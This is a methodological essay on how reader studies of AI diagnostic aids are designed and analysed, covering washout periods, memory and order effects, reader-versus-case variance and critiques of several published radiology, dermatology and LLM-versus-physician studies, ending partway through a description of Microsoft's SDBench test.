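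The four-session design is fully crossed. Radiologists saw all 60 patients in every session, 15 under each condition, and each patient moved to a new condition in the next session. This took months, so the team recruited staff radiologists from a Vietnamese hospital group that could guarantee they would stay. The other radiologists came through companies that read scans remotely. Results may therefore differ between the designs partly because the radiologists were different.

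Radiologists always judged a patient without AI before they saw its prediction, in case the two weeks between readings was not long enough for them to forget the patient. They had the clinical history at both readings for half the patients and at neither reading for the rest.

### What the AI and the history changed

The team measured error as the distance between a radiologist's probability and the reference standard. A radiologist who gives 80% when the panel says the finding is present has an error of 0.20. With the X-ray alone, the average error was 0.226. Adding the clinical history lowered it by 0.009, or 4%. Adding the AI predictions raised it by 0.003, which could be chance, and giving both together had no additional effect.

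Radiologists' probabilities started an average of 0.21 away from the AI's predictions and moved about 0.04 closer when the radiologists could see those predictions. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Even so, their average error stayed about the same, because seeing the predictions reduced error when the AI gave a finding a very low probability and increased it when the AI gave an intermediate one. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that radiologists gave the AI too little weight and also treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both were based on the same X-ray. That analysis needed each radiologist's judgment of the same patient with and without AI, so it used only the four-session and AI-second designs.

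The benefit of the history is less secure than the headline suggests, because the panel that set the reference standard had the history too. The researchers repeated the analysis with other reference standards:

| Reference standard | Change in error with the history |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai panel, with history | −0.009 |
| Other participants, with history | −0.014 |
| Other participants, X-ray only | +0.003 |

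Radiologists with the history agreed more with people who also had it, but no more with people who did not. This could be because the history leads everyone towards the truth, or merely because it leads everyone towards the same answer. The experiment had no biopsies or follow-up to show which. The benefit also shrank to 0.002 when the team first adjusted the radiologists' probabilities to match how often the panel found disease. Agarwal and colleagues call their results qualitatively robust, but this one is less robust than that suggests.

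### What a reader carries from one reading to the next

Suppose a radiologist reads an X-ray with a hazy patch on 2 March. The notes mention a week of coughing, and she diagnoses pneumonia. On 16 March she sees the same X-ray without the notes. Without a cough, pneumonia is less likely and cancer more so, and the study wants to know what she would make of the patch from the image alone. Several things may have survived the two weeks:

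1. She may recognise the case. This does no harm by itself, since knowing that she has seen an X-ray before does not tell her what is wrong with the patient.
2. She may remember the answer, or the facts behind it. If she recalls saying "pneumonia", or recalls the cough, her image-only reading is no longer image-only.
3. She has learned the task. She knows the software, has settled on how to use the slider, and may have a sense of how many patients in the set are ill. None of this requires her to remember a single case.
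4. She may be anchored on her first diagnosis, so that she gives it too much weight when she judges the evidence again. This can also happen when information is added. A radiologist who has just called the patch cancer may explain away a cough that she would otherwise have taken seriously.

A washout period reduces physicians' recognition of the cases and their memory of the answers, and it should weaken anchoring. It does little to remove learning effects, because physicians can keep a skill after they forget the cases they learned it from. Researchers have to control for those effects by balancing the order of the conditions.

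The four-session design gives a rough idea of how large learning effects can be. Radiologists spent about 80 seconds less per patient in the fourth session than in the first. Their error also fell by an estimated 0.023, though this may be partly due to chance. Agarwal and colleagues report no evidence of order effects on diagnostic quality, but their formal test appears to check whether the AI's effect changed between sessions, not whether radiologists improved.

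This drift could not favour any condition, because each session contained all four in equal numbers. If the radiologists had read every X-ray alone in the first session and with the history in the fourth, the history would have appeared to lower their error by about 0.032 instead of 0.009.

The team also checked for order effects by using only each radiologist's first condition in the no-repeat and four-session designs. These estimates do not differ significantly from the main ones, but their margins of error are more than four times as wide because they compare separate readers and use much less data. In this analysis, the history lowered error by 0.004, give or take 0.033, which is too imprecise to confirm or rule out a benefit of 0.009.

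### Adding information and taking it away

Now suppose the radiologist sees the X-ray alone first, then again with the notes. The notes can't affect her first answer because she hasn't read them yet. Remembering the image doesn't matter the second time because it is in front of her again. The study therefore needs no washout period between the two readings.

Haygood and Evans (2018), in *Memory Effects and Experimental Design*, call this sequential viewing. The reader commits to an answer from the image, immediately receives the extra information, and may then revise the answer. The reader is supposed to remember the image while weighing the new information. Researchers have often tested computer aids for mammography this way, because radiologists would use the aid alongside the mammogram in practice.

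Showing the history first spoils the later image-only reading, because the radiologist cannot choose to forget the history. Balancing the order only partly fixes this, since readers who start with the image alone have no such problem to offset the error. Suppose readers are right 70% of the time from the image alone and 80% with the history. Half of them start with the image alone and show the true gain of 10 points. The other half start with the history and still remember it for one case in five when they later see the image alone. They score 72% on that second reading, so their gain is 8 points and the average across both groups is 9. If they remembered the history for half the cases, the average would be 7.5. The error is modest, but it always makes the history look less useful than it is.

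An experiment that varies both AI and history has a further difficulty. One condition adds only the AI prediction to the X-ray and another adds only the history, so whichever comes first shows the reader something the other is meant to withhold. For example, a reader who has seen the AI prediction may still remember it when later given only the history. No ordering of all four conditions avoids this risk if the same reader sees the same patient in each. The AI-second design avoids it by showing the reader a patient's history both times or not at all, so it measures the effect of AI within patients and the effect of history between patients.

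Giving readers more information after their first reading also gives them a second look at the image. A radiologist might notice a faint nodule because she looked again, and researchers would credit the history or the AI. Anchoring can have the opposite effect, since a reader who has committed to a diagnosis may resist changing it. In the kidney trial described earlier, physicians who started out wrong often kept their own diagnosis when GPT-5 suggested the correct one. That could be anchoring or distrust of the model, and comparing their answers before and after cannot distinguish the two. A study can separate them by including readers who receive all the information from the start.

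In the chest X-ray experiment's no-repeat design, radiologists saw the AI prediction when they first saw a patient's case, while in the AI-second design they saw it after answering without it. Seeing the prediction moved their probabilities 0.040 closer to it in the no-repeat design and about 0.046 closer in the AI-second design. The difference is well within chance, and if anything it goes against anchoring, which would make radiologists move less after they had already answered. The AI's effect on error was also practically the same in both designs, so there is no sign that the second look helped.

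This evidence is useful, though not strong. Only 35 radiologists worked under the AI-second design, and the difference in error is uncertain by about 0.016 either way, which is more than the benefit of the history. These radiologists also went through all 50 patients before returning to any, so they may not have remembered their first answers well. Someone who gets the history seconds after committing to a diagnosis may be less willing to change that diagnosis.

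### How long radiologists remember an image

Agarwal and colleagues tested whether their two-week washout worked. If radiologists remembered an AI prediction from the first session, their probabilities for the same patient in the second session should have been closer to it. They were not, and predictions had an effect only while they were on the screen. This evidence is more direct than most evidence on memory because it comes from the radiologists' answers, not from their reports of what they remember.

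However, the test covers only AI predictions. A list of percentages for different abnormalities is much easier to forget than a clinical history such as "coughing blood since Christmas", so a two-week gap that is long enough for physicians to forget the predictions may be too short for them to forget the history.

Other studies have tested whether radiologists recognise images they have seen before. In *The "memory effect" for repeated radiologic observations*, Ryan, Haygood and colleagues (2011) asked 24 experienced radiologists to judge the position of a central line, a tube that runs into a large vein, on a set of chest X-rays. One to three days later, the radiologists looked at 40 images, 20 of them repeats, and rated on a six-point scale how sure they were that each had been in the first set. They rated an average of only 2.5 of the 20 repeats as definitely included at one centre and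 4.9 at the other. Random ratings would average 3.3. More of the repeats received less confident ratings, so Ryan and colleagues conclude that there is a memory effect, but mostly a vague one.

Recognising an image need not change the diagnosis. In a study of answers about the position of a central line, Haygood, Ryan and colleagues found that radiologists were no more likely to repeat their first answer on images they recognised and, if anything, were slightly less consistent on those. That is reassuring about repeated images, but a remembered history is harder to set aside, because radiologists can't check it by looking at the image again, as they can with the position of a line.

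Fink, Römer and colleagues found better recognition in a newer study, *Radiologists' memory as a data protection risk* (2026), but they had made remembering easy to test a worst case for patient privacy. Radiologists at German hospitals read ten chest X-rays, each with a made-up name and a short clinical description. After a median of 35 hours, they read 12 more, six of which were later X-rays of patients from the first set. The 33 radiologists with complete data said they remembered 50% of the returning patients, but also 20% of the new ones. They rarely remembered details, correctly recalling a patient's made-up name or place in the sequence in only 5 of 396 readings. A diagnostic study usually has far more than ten cases, which should weaken memory further.

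The best evidence on longer gaps comes from Evans, Marom and colleagues (2016), in *Radiologists remember mountains better than radiographs, or do they?*. Twelve radiologists tried to memorise 72 chest X-rays and took a recognition test straight afterwards. They were right 65% of the time, compared with 85% for photographs of everyday scenes and 50% for guessing. In a second experiment, 11 radiologists memorised X-rays of bones and joints, took a test 27 to 68 days later (50 on average), and did no better than guessing.

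Radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment spent almost three minutes on each patient, while Evans and colleagues showed each image for only three seconds. The longer look may leave a more durable memory. But participants in the memory tests were trying to remember the images, which readers in a diagnostic study usually don't do.

Ryan and colleagues recommend leaving out memorable cases instead, because their radiologists were better at recognising images with striking incidental abnormalities. This may be difficult, because when Evans and colleagues asked three chest specialists to predict which X-rays would be easy to recognise, the predictions were not significantly related to what the other radiologists remembered.

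### Whether four weeks is enough

Readers in these studies showed weak memory after a few days and none after about seven weeks. None of the studies specifically tested four weeks. The shortest gap in the delayed test by Evans and colleagues was 27 days, but the published result averages all participants, and most of the gaps were probably longer. The customary four weeks is therefore a sensible convention that falls between two measurements. It is probably long enough for plain images in a large set. There is much less evidence about memory for histories, so a study that has to show an image alone after showing it with its history should leave a gap of more than four weeks or, better, use different readers.

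Haygood, Smith and Sun (2018), in *Memory bias in observer-performance literature*, suggest that a more cautious gap of seven weeks between readings should be adequate. They reviewed 110 published experiments in radiology and found 68 in which memory could have biased the results. Of the 52 that reported whether there was a gap, only 19 had one of four weeks or more, and six had none. The median gap was 14 days.

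Practice still varies widely:

- *The Hidden Variable in Radiological Accuracy*, a 2026 comparison of monitors, left one week between readings by five emergency physicians.
- Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, left at least four weeks, and 45 days on average.
- Joyce, Kassar and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing light to the reading room*, left more than six months, and cited the 2011 study as the reason. That study tested a gap of days, so it supports having a washout but not any particular length.

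The aneurysm study also shows why the length of the washout and the order of the readings have to be considered together. Nine radiologists read 20 brain scans twice, with AI help on half of the scans in the first session and on the other half in the second. Half of the scans were therefore read with AI help first. The AI raised a false alarm on 10 of the 20 scans, and a radiologist who remembered one might have looked harder at the same artery when later reading without help. That would make the AI's influence seem smaller than it was, so the study relies on its washout for the scans read with AI help first.

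### A fixed order in the lung-cancer pilot

The lung-cancer pilot, *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, instead ordered its conditions by how much each could reveal. Radiologists first read 90 X-rays unaided, half of them from patients with lung cancer. In the next two sessions, they read the same X-rays with an AI result of "normal" or "abnormal". The researchers told them in one of these sessions that the hospital would keep the AI result on file, and in the other that it would delete it. The last session added a box around the suspicious area. Only the order of the two middle sessions varied between radiologists.

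The AI was a sham. The researchers wrote the verdicts themselves, made 12 of them wrong on purpose, and used the same ones in all three AI sessions, while telling the radiologists that each session tested a different program. Six radiologists took part, and the researchers excluded one who had seen through the story. The errors on the 12 cases with wrong verdicts were:

| Session | Cancers missed when the AI said "normal" | False alarms when the AI said "abnormal" |
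|---|---|---|
| No AI (always first) | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept on file | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept, with box (always last) | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The order prevents the AI's verdicts from influencing the unaided reading, and its boxes from influencing the readings without boxes, but it also means that readers have had more practice by the time they see the later displays. How much this matters depends on whether practice would raise or lower each result.

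Practice cannot explain the harm from wrong AI verdicts, because practice should reduce errors, and errors on these cases went up. A general change in how readily radiologists recommended follow-up cannot explain it either, because missed cancers and false alarms both rose. The exact sizes of these increases are very uncertain, as the figures for missed cancers come from four patients and five radiologists.

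The evidence that the box helped is much weaker. Missed cancers fell from 33.0% to 20.7% with the box, and the researchers suggest that it freed the radiologists' attention for the rest of the image. But the box always came in the fourth session. By then the radiologists had seen every X-ray three times and the same wrong AI verdicts twice, so missed cancers might have fallen even without the box. The same objection applies to the finding that radiologists did better with AI when its verdict was right, because practice would improve those readings too.

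Only the comparison between keeping and deleting the result avoids this distortion from order, although the five radiologists were split three to two. The comparison showed a small difference in false alarms (86.0% against 80.5%) and no significant difference in missed cancers.

The fixed order may also have been unnecessary for the display with the box. The sessions were just over 16 weeks apart on average, and by then radiologists probably remember few images. The researchers could have varied the order of the box display and the other two AI displays. This would have removed the problem of practice, in exchange for a smaller risk that someone would remember where a box had been. Keeping the unaided reading first is easier to defend, because radiologists who remembered the AI's verdict would distort the baseline for every other comparison. In that case, a few extra radiologists who read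 the X-rays without AI in all four sessions would show how much people improve through repetition alone.

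## A skin-condition study in which no clinician read a case twice

A study needs no washout period if no clinician reads the same case twice. Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Development and Assessment of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Tool for Skin Condition Diagnosis*, asked 20 primary care physicians and 20 nurse practitioners to diagnose about 1,000 skin cases from past remote consultations. Each clinician read each case once. The researchers randomized whether a clinician saw a given case with or without the AI's suggestions, and alternated the two conditions in batches of 50 cases. A follow-up analysis of the same data, *Race- and Ethnicity-Stratified Analysis of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Tool*, explains that the researchers wanted "to avoid memory effects from incomplete washout".

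The cases covered 120 skin conditions, and a panel of three dermatologists set the reference diagnosis for each case. Physicians agreed with the panel in 48% of cases without the AI and 58% with it. Nurse practitioners' agreement rose from 46% to 58%. The AI alone agreed with the panel in 63% of cases, so both groups would have done better, on average, by copying its first suggestion.

The system that scored 63% is more than five years old, so its score is weak evidence of what a current model would achieve on the same cases. *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* reports a similar test of the newer PanDerm, in which 37 readers raised their top-3 accuracy from 54% to 63.4% with the model's help. The cases, readers and measure all differ from those of the 2021 study, so comparing the two gains does not show whether AI help has become more useful.

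Readers in the PanDerm study diagnosed each of up to 50 cases both with and without the AI, so their answers can show how often a reader dropped a wrong or a correct diagnosis after seeing the model's suggestion. The 2021 study can't show this because no clinician read a case twice, as in the no-repeat design of the chest X-ray experiment.

The design also allows cross-contamination, because clinicians can carry what they learn from the AI into their unaided batches. A clinician who has just seen the AI suggest a fungal infection for several pale patches may think of it without help in the next batch. Unaided accuracy would then rise, and the AI would look less useful than it is. Alternating the batches balances out practice and fatigue but not this learning. Adding a few clinicians who never see the AI's suggestions, and comparing their accuracy with the others' unaided accuracy, would show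 whether it had occurred.

### Four ways to allocate the cases

The grid below shows four allocations for two readers and four cases. U means the reader works unaided, and A means the reader has the AI's help. If a cell has two letters, the reader sees the case twice, in that order.

| Allocation | Reader | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed, one condition per session | 1 | U, A | U, A | U, A | U, A |
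| | 2 | U, A | U, A | U, A | U, A |
| Crossover in two sessions | 1 | U, A | U, A | A, U | A, U |
| | 2 | A, U | A, U | U, A | U, A |
| One reading per reader and case | 1 | U | A | U | A |
| | 2 | A | U | A | U |
| Separate groups | 1 | U | U | U | U |
| | 2 | A | A | A | A |

The crossover is a crossed design with a balanced timetable. With the same readers and cases, the other two allocations need half as many readings, but they have different weaknesses.

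| Allocation | What can contaminate it | Readings in the grid | What it confounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed, one condition per session | Memory of the first reading | 16 | The condition with practice and fatigue |
| Crossover in two sessions | Memory of the first reading, including the AI's output for half the cases | 16 | The condition with whatever readers carry over from the first session, if that differs between the two orders |
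| One reading per reader and case | Lessons from the AI on other cases | 8 | For each reader, the condition with the difficulty of the cases |
| Separate groups | Nothing, unless readers talk to each other | 8 | The condition with the readers' skill |

When each reader reads each case only once, a reader may by chance get easier cases under one condition. In the grid, Reader 1 has the AI's help on cases 2 and 4. If those two cases are easy, the results will overstate the AI's benefit for Reader 1 and understate it for Reader 2 by about the same amount, so the errors roughly cancel in the average. In the 2021 study, random assignment across 40 clinicians approximately canceled such errors. The study needed about 42,000 readings, while a crossed design with the same clinicians and cases would have needed about 84,000.

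*A multicenter study of artificial intelligence-aided software* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used a crossover design. Sixteen radiologists each read 30 prostate MRI scans, 15 with AI and 15 without, then read them again four weeks later with the conditions switched. Specificity rose from 57.7% to 71.7% with AI. Sensitivity also rose, from 88.3% to 93.9%, but that increase could be due to chance. The software highlighted suspicious areas, and each radiologist read half the scans with AI first, so the comparison depends on the four-week washout being long enough for them to forget those areas, as in the aneurysm study.

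Sometimes a study has to use separate groups of readers. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* (Hillis and Schartz, 2018) gives the example of comparing residents with fully trained radiologists, since nobody can be both. Separate groups also require more readers and more readings. In the paper's example of comparing two kinds of heart-and-vessel MRI, a crossed study would need 8 readers and 134 cases, or 2,144 readings, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 in the area under the ROC curve. A study with separate groups would need 20 readers and 135 cases, or 2,700 readings.

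### How readers' skill affects the error

Whether a physician gets a case right depends on the physician's skill, the difficulty of the case and the study condition (with or without AI). These factors also interact, meaning the effect of one varies with another. AI may help some physicians more than others, which is an interaction between physician and condition. It may help with eczema but not with rare infections, which is an interaction between case and condition. A physician may also be good with rashes and poor with moles, which is an interaction between physician and case.

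In a separate-groups design, the readers' skill can easily swamp the effect of the condition. Suppose each group has *n* readers, and physicians' true accuracy varies with a standard deviation of *s*. The average of *n* randomly chosen physicians has a variance of *s*²/*n*. The comparison involves two independent groups, so their variances add up to 2*s*²/*n*. The readers' part of the standard error of the difference is the square root of that:

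reader part of the standard error = *s*√(2/*n*)

As an illustration, assume *s* is 7.6 percentage points. The margin in the last column is 1.96 standard errors and excludes error from the choice of cases.

| Readers in each group | Reader part of the standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.8 points | ±9.4 points |
| 12 | 3.1 points | ±6.1 points |
| 20 | 2.4 points | ±4.7 points |

An effect of 10 points, like the one for physicians in the 2021 skin study, would barely exceed the margin for five readers per group. The correct margin for so few readers is even wider, because researchers also have to estimate *s* from them.

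*s* should describe true differences in skill. The spread of scores in a small study is usually larger, because luck adds to it. If every physician had a true accuracy of 60% and read 50 different cases, their scores would still vary with a standard deviation of about 7 points. Researchers who put that figure into the formula would greatly overestimate how many readers they need.

A crossed design removes the readers' average skill from the error, because each reader's skill appears in both of that reader's scores and disappears when one is subtracted from the other. Consider three hypothetical physicians:

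| Physician | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 57% | 7 points |
| B | 60% | 66% | 6 points |
| C | 70% | 78% | 8 points |

The physicians differ by up to 21 points, but their gains differ by only 2. The average gain is 7 points, with a standard error of about 0.6. If the two columns came from six different physicians, the average difference would still be 7 points, but its standard error would be more than 8.

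The crossed design does not remove the interaction between reader and condition. If physicians' true gains have a standard deviation of *d*, the readers' part of the standard error is *d*/√*n*, where *n* is the number of readers. With five readers and a *d* of 4 points, it is 1.8 points, compared with 4.8 for separate groups of five. The design has little advantage when AI helps some physicians a great deal and harms others.

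The 2021 skin study has most of the same benefit because every clinician worked under both conditions. Each clinician's average skill still cancels out, but they read different cases under the two conditions, so some difference in difficulty remains. Each clinician read about 520 cases per condition, so the standard error of one clinician's gain is about 3 points. For the average gain across 20 physicians, it falls to about 0.7 points, provided that cases were randomly assigned separately for each physician.

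### Why more cases cannot replace readers

When a study compares physicians directly with a model, the physicians' skill does not cancel, even if both read the same cases. The model's score does not include a physician's skill that could be subtracted, and the study is trying to measure physicians' average skill. The readers' part of the standard error is then *s*/√*n*, or 3.4 points for five physicians if *s* is again 7.6.

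Suppose five physicians each read 1,000 cases and are right 60% of the time. A researcher who treats the 5,000 answers as independent will report a standard error of 0.7 points. The readings give a very precise estimate of these five physicians' accuracy, but the five may be better or worse than most physicians, and having them read more cases would not reduce that uncertainty. As an estimate for physicians in general, their average has a standard error of at least 3.4 points, about five times as large.

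Statisticians express this choice by treating readers as fixed, which limits the conclusion to those readers, or as random, which means they represent a wider group. If readers are random, the analysis has to allow for other readers performing differently. The same distinction applies to cases.

Hillis and Schartz work through an example with real data from five radiologists who looked for a torn aorta on MRI scans of 114 patients. They calculate how many cases a new crossed study would need to detect the same 0.05 difference in area under the curve:

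| Readers | Cases needed to generalise to other readers |
|---|---|
| 3 | More than 2,000 |
| 5 | 213 |
| 6 | 170 |
| 8 | 134 |

If readers are treated as fixed, five readers would need only 126 cases, but the result would not apply to other radiologists. In a study that aims to generalise, going from three readers to five would reduce the number of patients needed by well over a thousand, because having each reader read more cases does not reduce the uncertainty about readers. Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers for such a study, and preferably more. Four is a low minimum for comparing physicians with a model, because differences in readers' average skill remain part of the error.

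### Methods that allow for both readers and cases

Radiology researchers use the term "multi-reader multi-case study" for a study in which several readers each read many cases. *Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis* gives the typical size as 4 to 10 readers, with 25 to 100 patients who have the disease and as many who do not. It names two common analyses whose results generalise to both readers and cases, one by Obuchowski and Rockette and one by Gallas.

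The Obuchowski–Rockette method starts by reducing the data to one accuracy score for each reader under each condition. It then describes each score as a sum:

score = overall average + effect of the condition + reader's skill + reader-by-condition interaction + error

The errors are correlated because the readers saw the same patients, so an unusually hard set of cases lowers everybody's score. The method estimates this correlation for the same reader under different conditions, for different readers under the same condition, and for different readers under different conditions. One way is to leave out one case at a time and recalculate all the scores. The final test compares the average difference between conditions with the variation expected from drawing new readers and new cases.

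The method works with the area under the curve, sensitivity or specificity. Hillis and Schartz distribute free software for planning studies that use it, and *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026) cites iMRMC, an FDA program for analysing them.

A mixed-effects model serves a similar purpose for individual right and wrong answers, and it handles uneven allocations more easily. *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026) gave each of 32 readers 25 patients drawn at random from a set of 195. Readers assessed each patient first without AI help and then with it. Many patients went to several readers, so the 800 pairs of readings covered only 192 patients. The main model gave each reader and each patient a separate baseline, so that neither a strong reader nor an easy patient counted as evidence for the AI.

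Giving each reader a separate baseline accounts for differences in skill, but the model still applies the same AI-related change to everyone's odds of being right. If some readers benefit and others do not, the margin of error will be too narrow. The laryngeal study checked for this with a second model in which the effect could vary between readers. The second model is the safer choice for a main analysis, at least when there are enough readers to fit it.

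Many published studies use simpler tests. Sun and colleagues compared specificity with a chi-square test, which assumes that all readings are independent. Their margin of error for the 14-point gain in specificity, 6.4 to 21.4 points, is almost exactly what 600 separate patients would give. But the study had 300 patients without cancer, and the same radiologist read each case twice. Ignoring this pairing usually makes the margin too wide, and ignoring differences between radiologists usually makes it too narrow. The two mistakes may partly cancel, but readers can't tell from the published margin whether they do.

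A split-plot design divides the readers, the cases or both into groups, so that not every reader reads every case. In one version, separate groups of readers each work under only one condition. In another, each reader has their own set of cases and reads them under every condition. A third version divides the readers and cases into blocks and uses a crossed design within each block.

Splitting the cases among readers yields more new information per reading, because a second opinion on the same patient adds less than an opinion on a new one. But the study then needs more patients with a confirmed diagnosis. *Evaluating the resolution of AI-based accelerated MR reconstruction* (2026) split its cases because its readers had little time. It calculated that showing a model performed similarly to human readers would take at least 640 cases with four readers, each reading 160 different ones. The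 extra cases do not make the human result more representative of other readers, because it would still come from only four people.

### Eight physicians in five blocks

The comparison of the product Doctorina with eight physicians, which gave Doctorina a lead of 25.0 points in top-1 accuracy, used an allocation in blocks. Nkansah and colleagues divided their 150 synthetic cases into five sets of 30. They made two packets from each set, with the same cases in a different order, and gave each physician one packet. Two of the ten packets were left over, so the blocks ended up uneven:

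| Block of 30 cases | Physicians |
|---|---|
| 1 | P04 |
| 2 | P01, P08 |
| 3 | P02 |
| 4 | P03, P07 |
| 5 | P05, P06 |

Because Doctorina attempted all 150 cases, a hard block lowered both its score and the physician's, and the overall comparison does not depend on which physician had the harder cases. Doctorina led in every block, by 10.0 to 46.7 points, so no single weak physician produced the whole gap.

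The range is harder to interpret. In blocks 1 and 3, only one physician read the cases, so a large gap could mean that the physician was weak or that the cases were hard for physicians in general. Chance also affects the gap, which has a standard error of about 11 points for one physician on 30 cases. Researchers could fairly compare P01 with P08, but not with P02, because P01 and P02 had no cases in common.

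The published margin of 17.7 to 32.7 points comes from resampling cases while keeping the same eight physicians, so it covers only how much the lead might change if they read other cases of the same kind. Allowing for other physicians widens it. If *s* is 7.6, eight physicians add a reader part of 2.7 points, and the margin becomes roughly 16 to 34. Doctorina would still be well ahead, so the small number of physicians is not enough to explain its lead.

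This correction assumes that the eight physicians were a random sample, but the researchers selected them deliberately through direct professional outreach. Three were second-year residents, and all eight worked through their cases in a single session of about six hours. Nkansah and colleagues report that nobody recorded how the packets were assigned. No formula can correct for these choices. The study supports the conclusion that Doctorina did better than these eight physicians on these cases under these conditions. It gives weaker support to a claim about family doctors in Poland.

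The same 240 readings could have supported more conclusions. Two physicians read each of 90 cases, but always in the same three pairs. Spreading those cases over all 28 possible pairs would have given each physician about three cases in common with every other. An analysis could then have begun to separate physicians' skill from the difficulty of the cases, with no extra work.

### Sixty physicians and the cases they preferred

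*Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used far more physicians and gave each far fewer cases. Sixty practitioners each wrote reports on 6 of 60 real outpatient cases, so that six practitioners covered each case. The study also ran 16 language models available in September 2025 on all 60 cases. Five senior specialists scored the reports from 1 to 5 on nine aspects of diagnosis and treatment, without knowing the source of each report. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, averaged 0.667 points more than the physicians and scored above the physicians' average in 58 of the 60 cases.

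Spreading the work over 60 physicians is a strength of the study. The readers' part of the standard error is about 13% of the spread between physicians, compared with 35% when there are eight. Xie and colleagues used a statistical model that gave each case its own baseline but did not include differences between physicians. This omission would be serious with five or eight physicians, but with 60 it probably makes little difference to the average.

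Physicians could state which cases they were willing to take, and the researchers matched cases to their specialties where possible. This resembles practice, where a patient with a thyroid problem usually sees a doctor who treats them. It should also raise the physicians' scores, in which case the models' lead over randomly assigned physicians would be larger.

However, the matching can't have worked well for everyone. Eleven of the 60 physicians were paediatricians, and the youngest patient in the test set was 26. Another 18 specialised in acupuncture or in tuina, a form of therapeutic massage. Both are common treatments for musculoskeletal pain, but the test set had no such cases. Nearly half the physicians may therefore have worked mostly outside their usual field, so the rule may have favoured physicians much less than it seems.

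Physicians' preferences also complicate the results for individual cases. Xie and colleagues report that the models often had a larger advantage on difficult cases, which they identified partly from the physicians' low scores. But a case that few physicians wanted would have gone to people with no particular interest or experience in it. Their scores would be low, so the case would look difficult and the models would appear to have a larger advantage on it. Random assignment would have ruled out this explanation.

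The researchers also departed from a random sample when they chose which physicians to keep. They recruited 67 and dropped seven whose reports were incomplete or in the wrong format. Dropping them probably raised the physicians' average a little, while models that produced repetitive and plainly wrong reports stayed in the comparison.

With this allocation, the study shows that the leading models earned higher expert scores than practising physicians who had some choice of cases. It doesn't show how a typical physician would do on a typical case, or which specialties did better than the models. Each physician had only six cases, partly self-chosen, so no individual's score is a reliable measure of that physician's skill.

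In a smaller experiment within the study, seven junior physicians wrote reports on the test cases before and after seeing DeepSeek's suggestions. Their average score rose by 0.836 points (*p* = 0.016). The test treated each physician as one observation, which is appropriate for a conclusion about physicians. All seven improved, which gives the smallest *p*-value this test can produce with seven people, so adding more cases could not have lowered it. Because all seven worked unaided first, some of the improvement may come from a second look at the cases.

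### Readers and their own hospital's patients

A reader may already know a case before the study begins. Rockall, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Development and Evaluation of Machine Learning in Whole-Body Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, tested whether AI helped radiologists find cancer that had spread. Their 188 scans came from earlier trials at 16 hospitals, and seven of the study's 18 experienced radiologists had worked on those trials. These seven could have reported on the same scans or heard colleagues discuss how a patient's disease developed. The reference standard came from meetings that reviewed each patient's scans, treatment and outcome over at least a year.

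The researchers therefore assigned scans at random but never gave radiologists a scan from their own hospital. They also balanced the allocation by cancer type, hospital and whether the disease had spread, so that each radiologist had a similar mix. Otherwise, radiologists at a hospital that sent many advanced cases would have read an easier set than everyone else, because those cases were excluded from their set.

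Each experienced radiologist read 15 or 16 scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once with AI help and once without. A second experienced radiologist also read 93 of the scans so that the team could measure how often radiologists agreed, for 562 readings in total. In a fully crossed design, every radiologist would have read all 188 scans twice, which comes to 376 readings each and 6,768 for the group. That was hardly practical when each scan takes tens of minutes to read.

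The AI made no clear difference to accuracy. Experienced radiologists found the spread of cancer in 70.0% of affected patients without AI and 66.0% with it, a difference of two patients out of 50. The margin of error for this difference runs from a loss of 13.5 points to a gain of 5.5, so the study cannot rule out a modest benefit or a considerable harm.

Radiologists were 32% faster in the second round than in the first. If everyone had worked without AI first and with it second, Rockall and colleagues could have credited the software with most of that gain. Because the timetable was balanced, with both conditions in each round, they could separate the effect of the AI from the effect of the round. Over both rounds, the AI reduced reading time by only 6.2%, which could be chance.

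Excluding readers by hospital is easy because every scan is labelled with the hospital that produced it. But this misses radiologists who have changed jobs or who saw a patient's scan at a regional meeting. Researchers can avoid most of these repeat readings by asking readers to report any patient they recognise and reassigning the case before anyone records an answer.

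## Microsoft's diagnostic system and physicians with and without reference materials

In June 2025, Microsoft researchers reported that their diagnostic system solved difficult cases about four times as often as experienced physicians. In a later version of the study, published in *Science* in October 2026, they reported that it did so more than twice as often. The system's accuracy was nearly the same in both versions. The main change was that physicians in the second comparison could use textbooks and the internet, while those in the first had no reference materials.

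The first version is the preprint *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*. King and Nori (2025) described the system's accuracy as "more than four times higher" than the physicians' in the accompanying announcement, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*. The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), a Reuters report on the *Science* paper, gives the later comparison.

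### How the test works

The researchers turned 304 case conferences from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, published between 2017 and 2025, into a test called SDBench. Most diagnostic tests hand over the whole case at once. In SDBench, the physician or AI system has to work out what to ask:

1. The participant reads an opening summary of two or three sentences. One describes a 52-year-old man in Argentina with fever, respiratory failure and shadows on his lung scan.
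2. The participant asks questions about the patient's history or examination, or orders tests by name. "Blood work" is too vague, but "complete blood count" is acceptable.
3. A language model called the gatekeeper replies. It has the full case file, including the final diagnosis, but its instructions are to give only the finding requested, without interpreting it.
4. When ready, the participant commits to a single diagnosis.
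5. A second language model, the judge, compares this with the published diagnosis and scores it from 1 to 5. Software also estimates the cost of the visits and tests.

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 5 | The published diagnosis, or a more specific version of it |
| 4 | The right disease with a minor detail missing or slightly wrong, so that treatment would hardly change |
| 3 | The right general category, but with a major error such as the wrong cause or site |
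| 2 | Only a superficial resemblance |
| 1 | No meaningful overlap |

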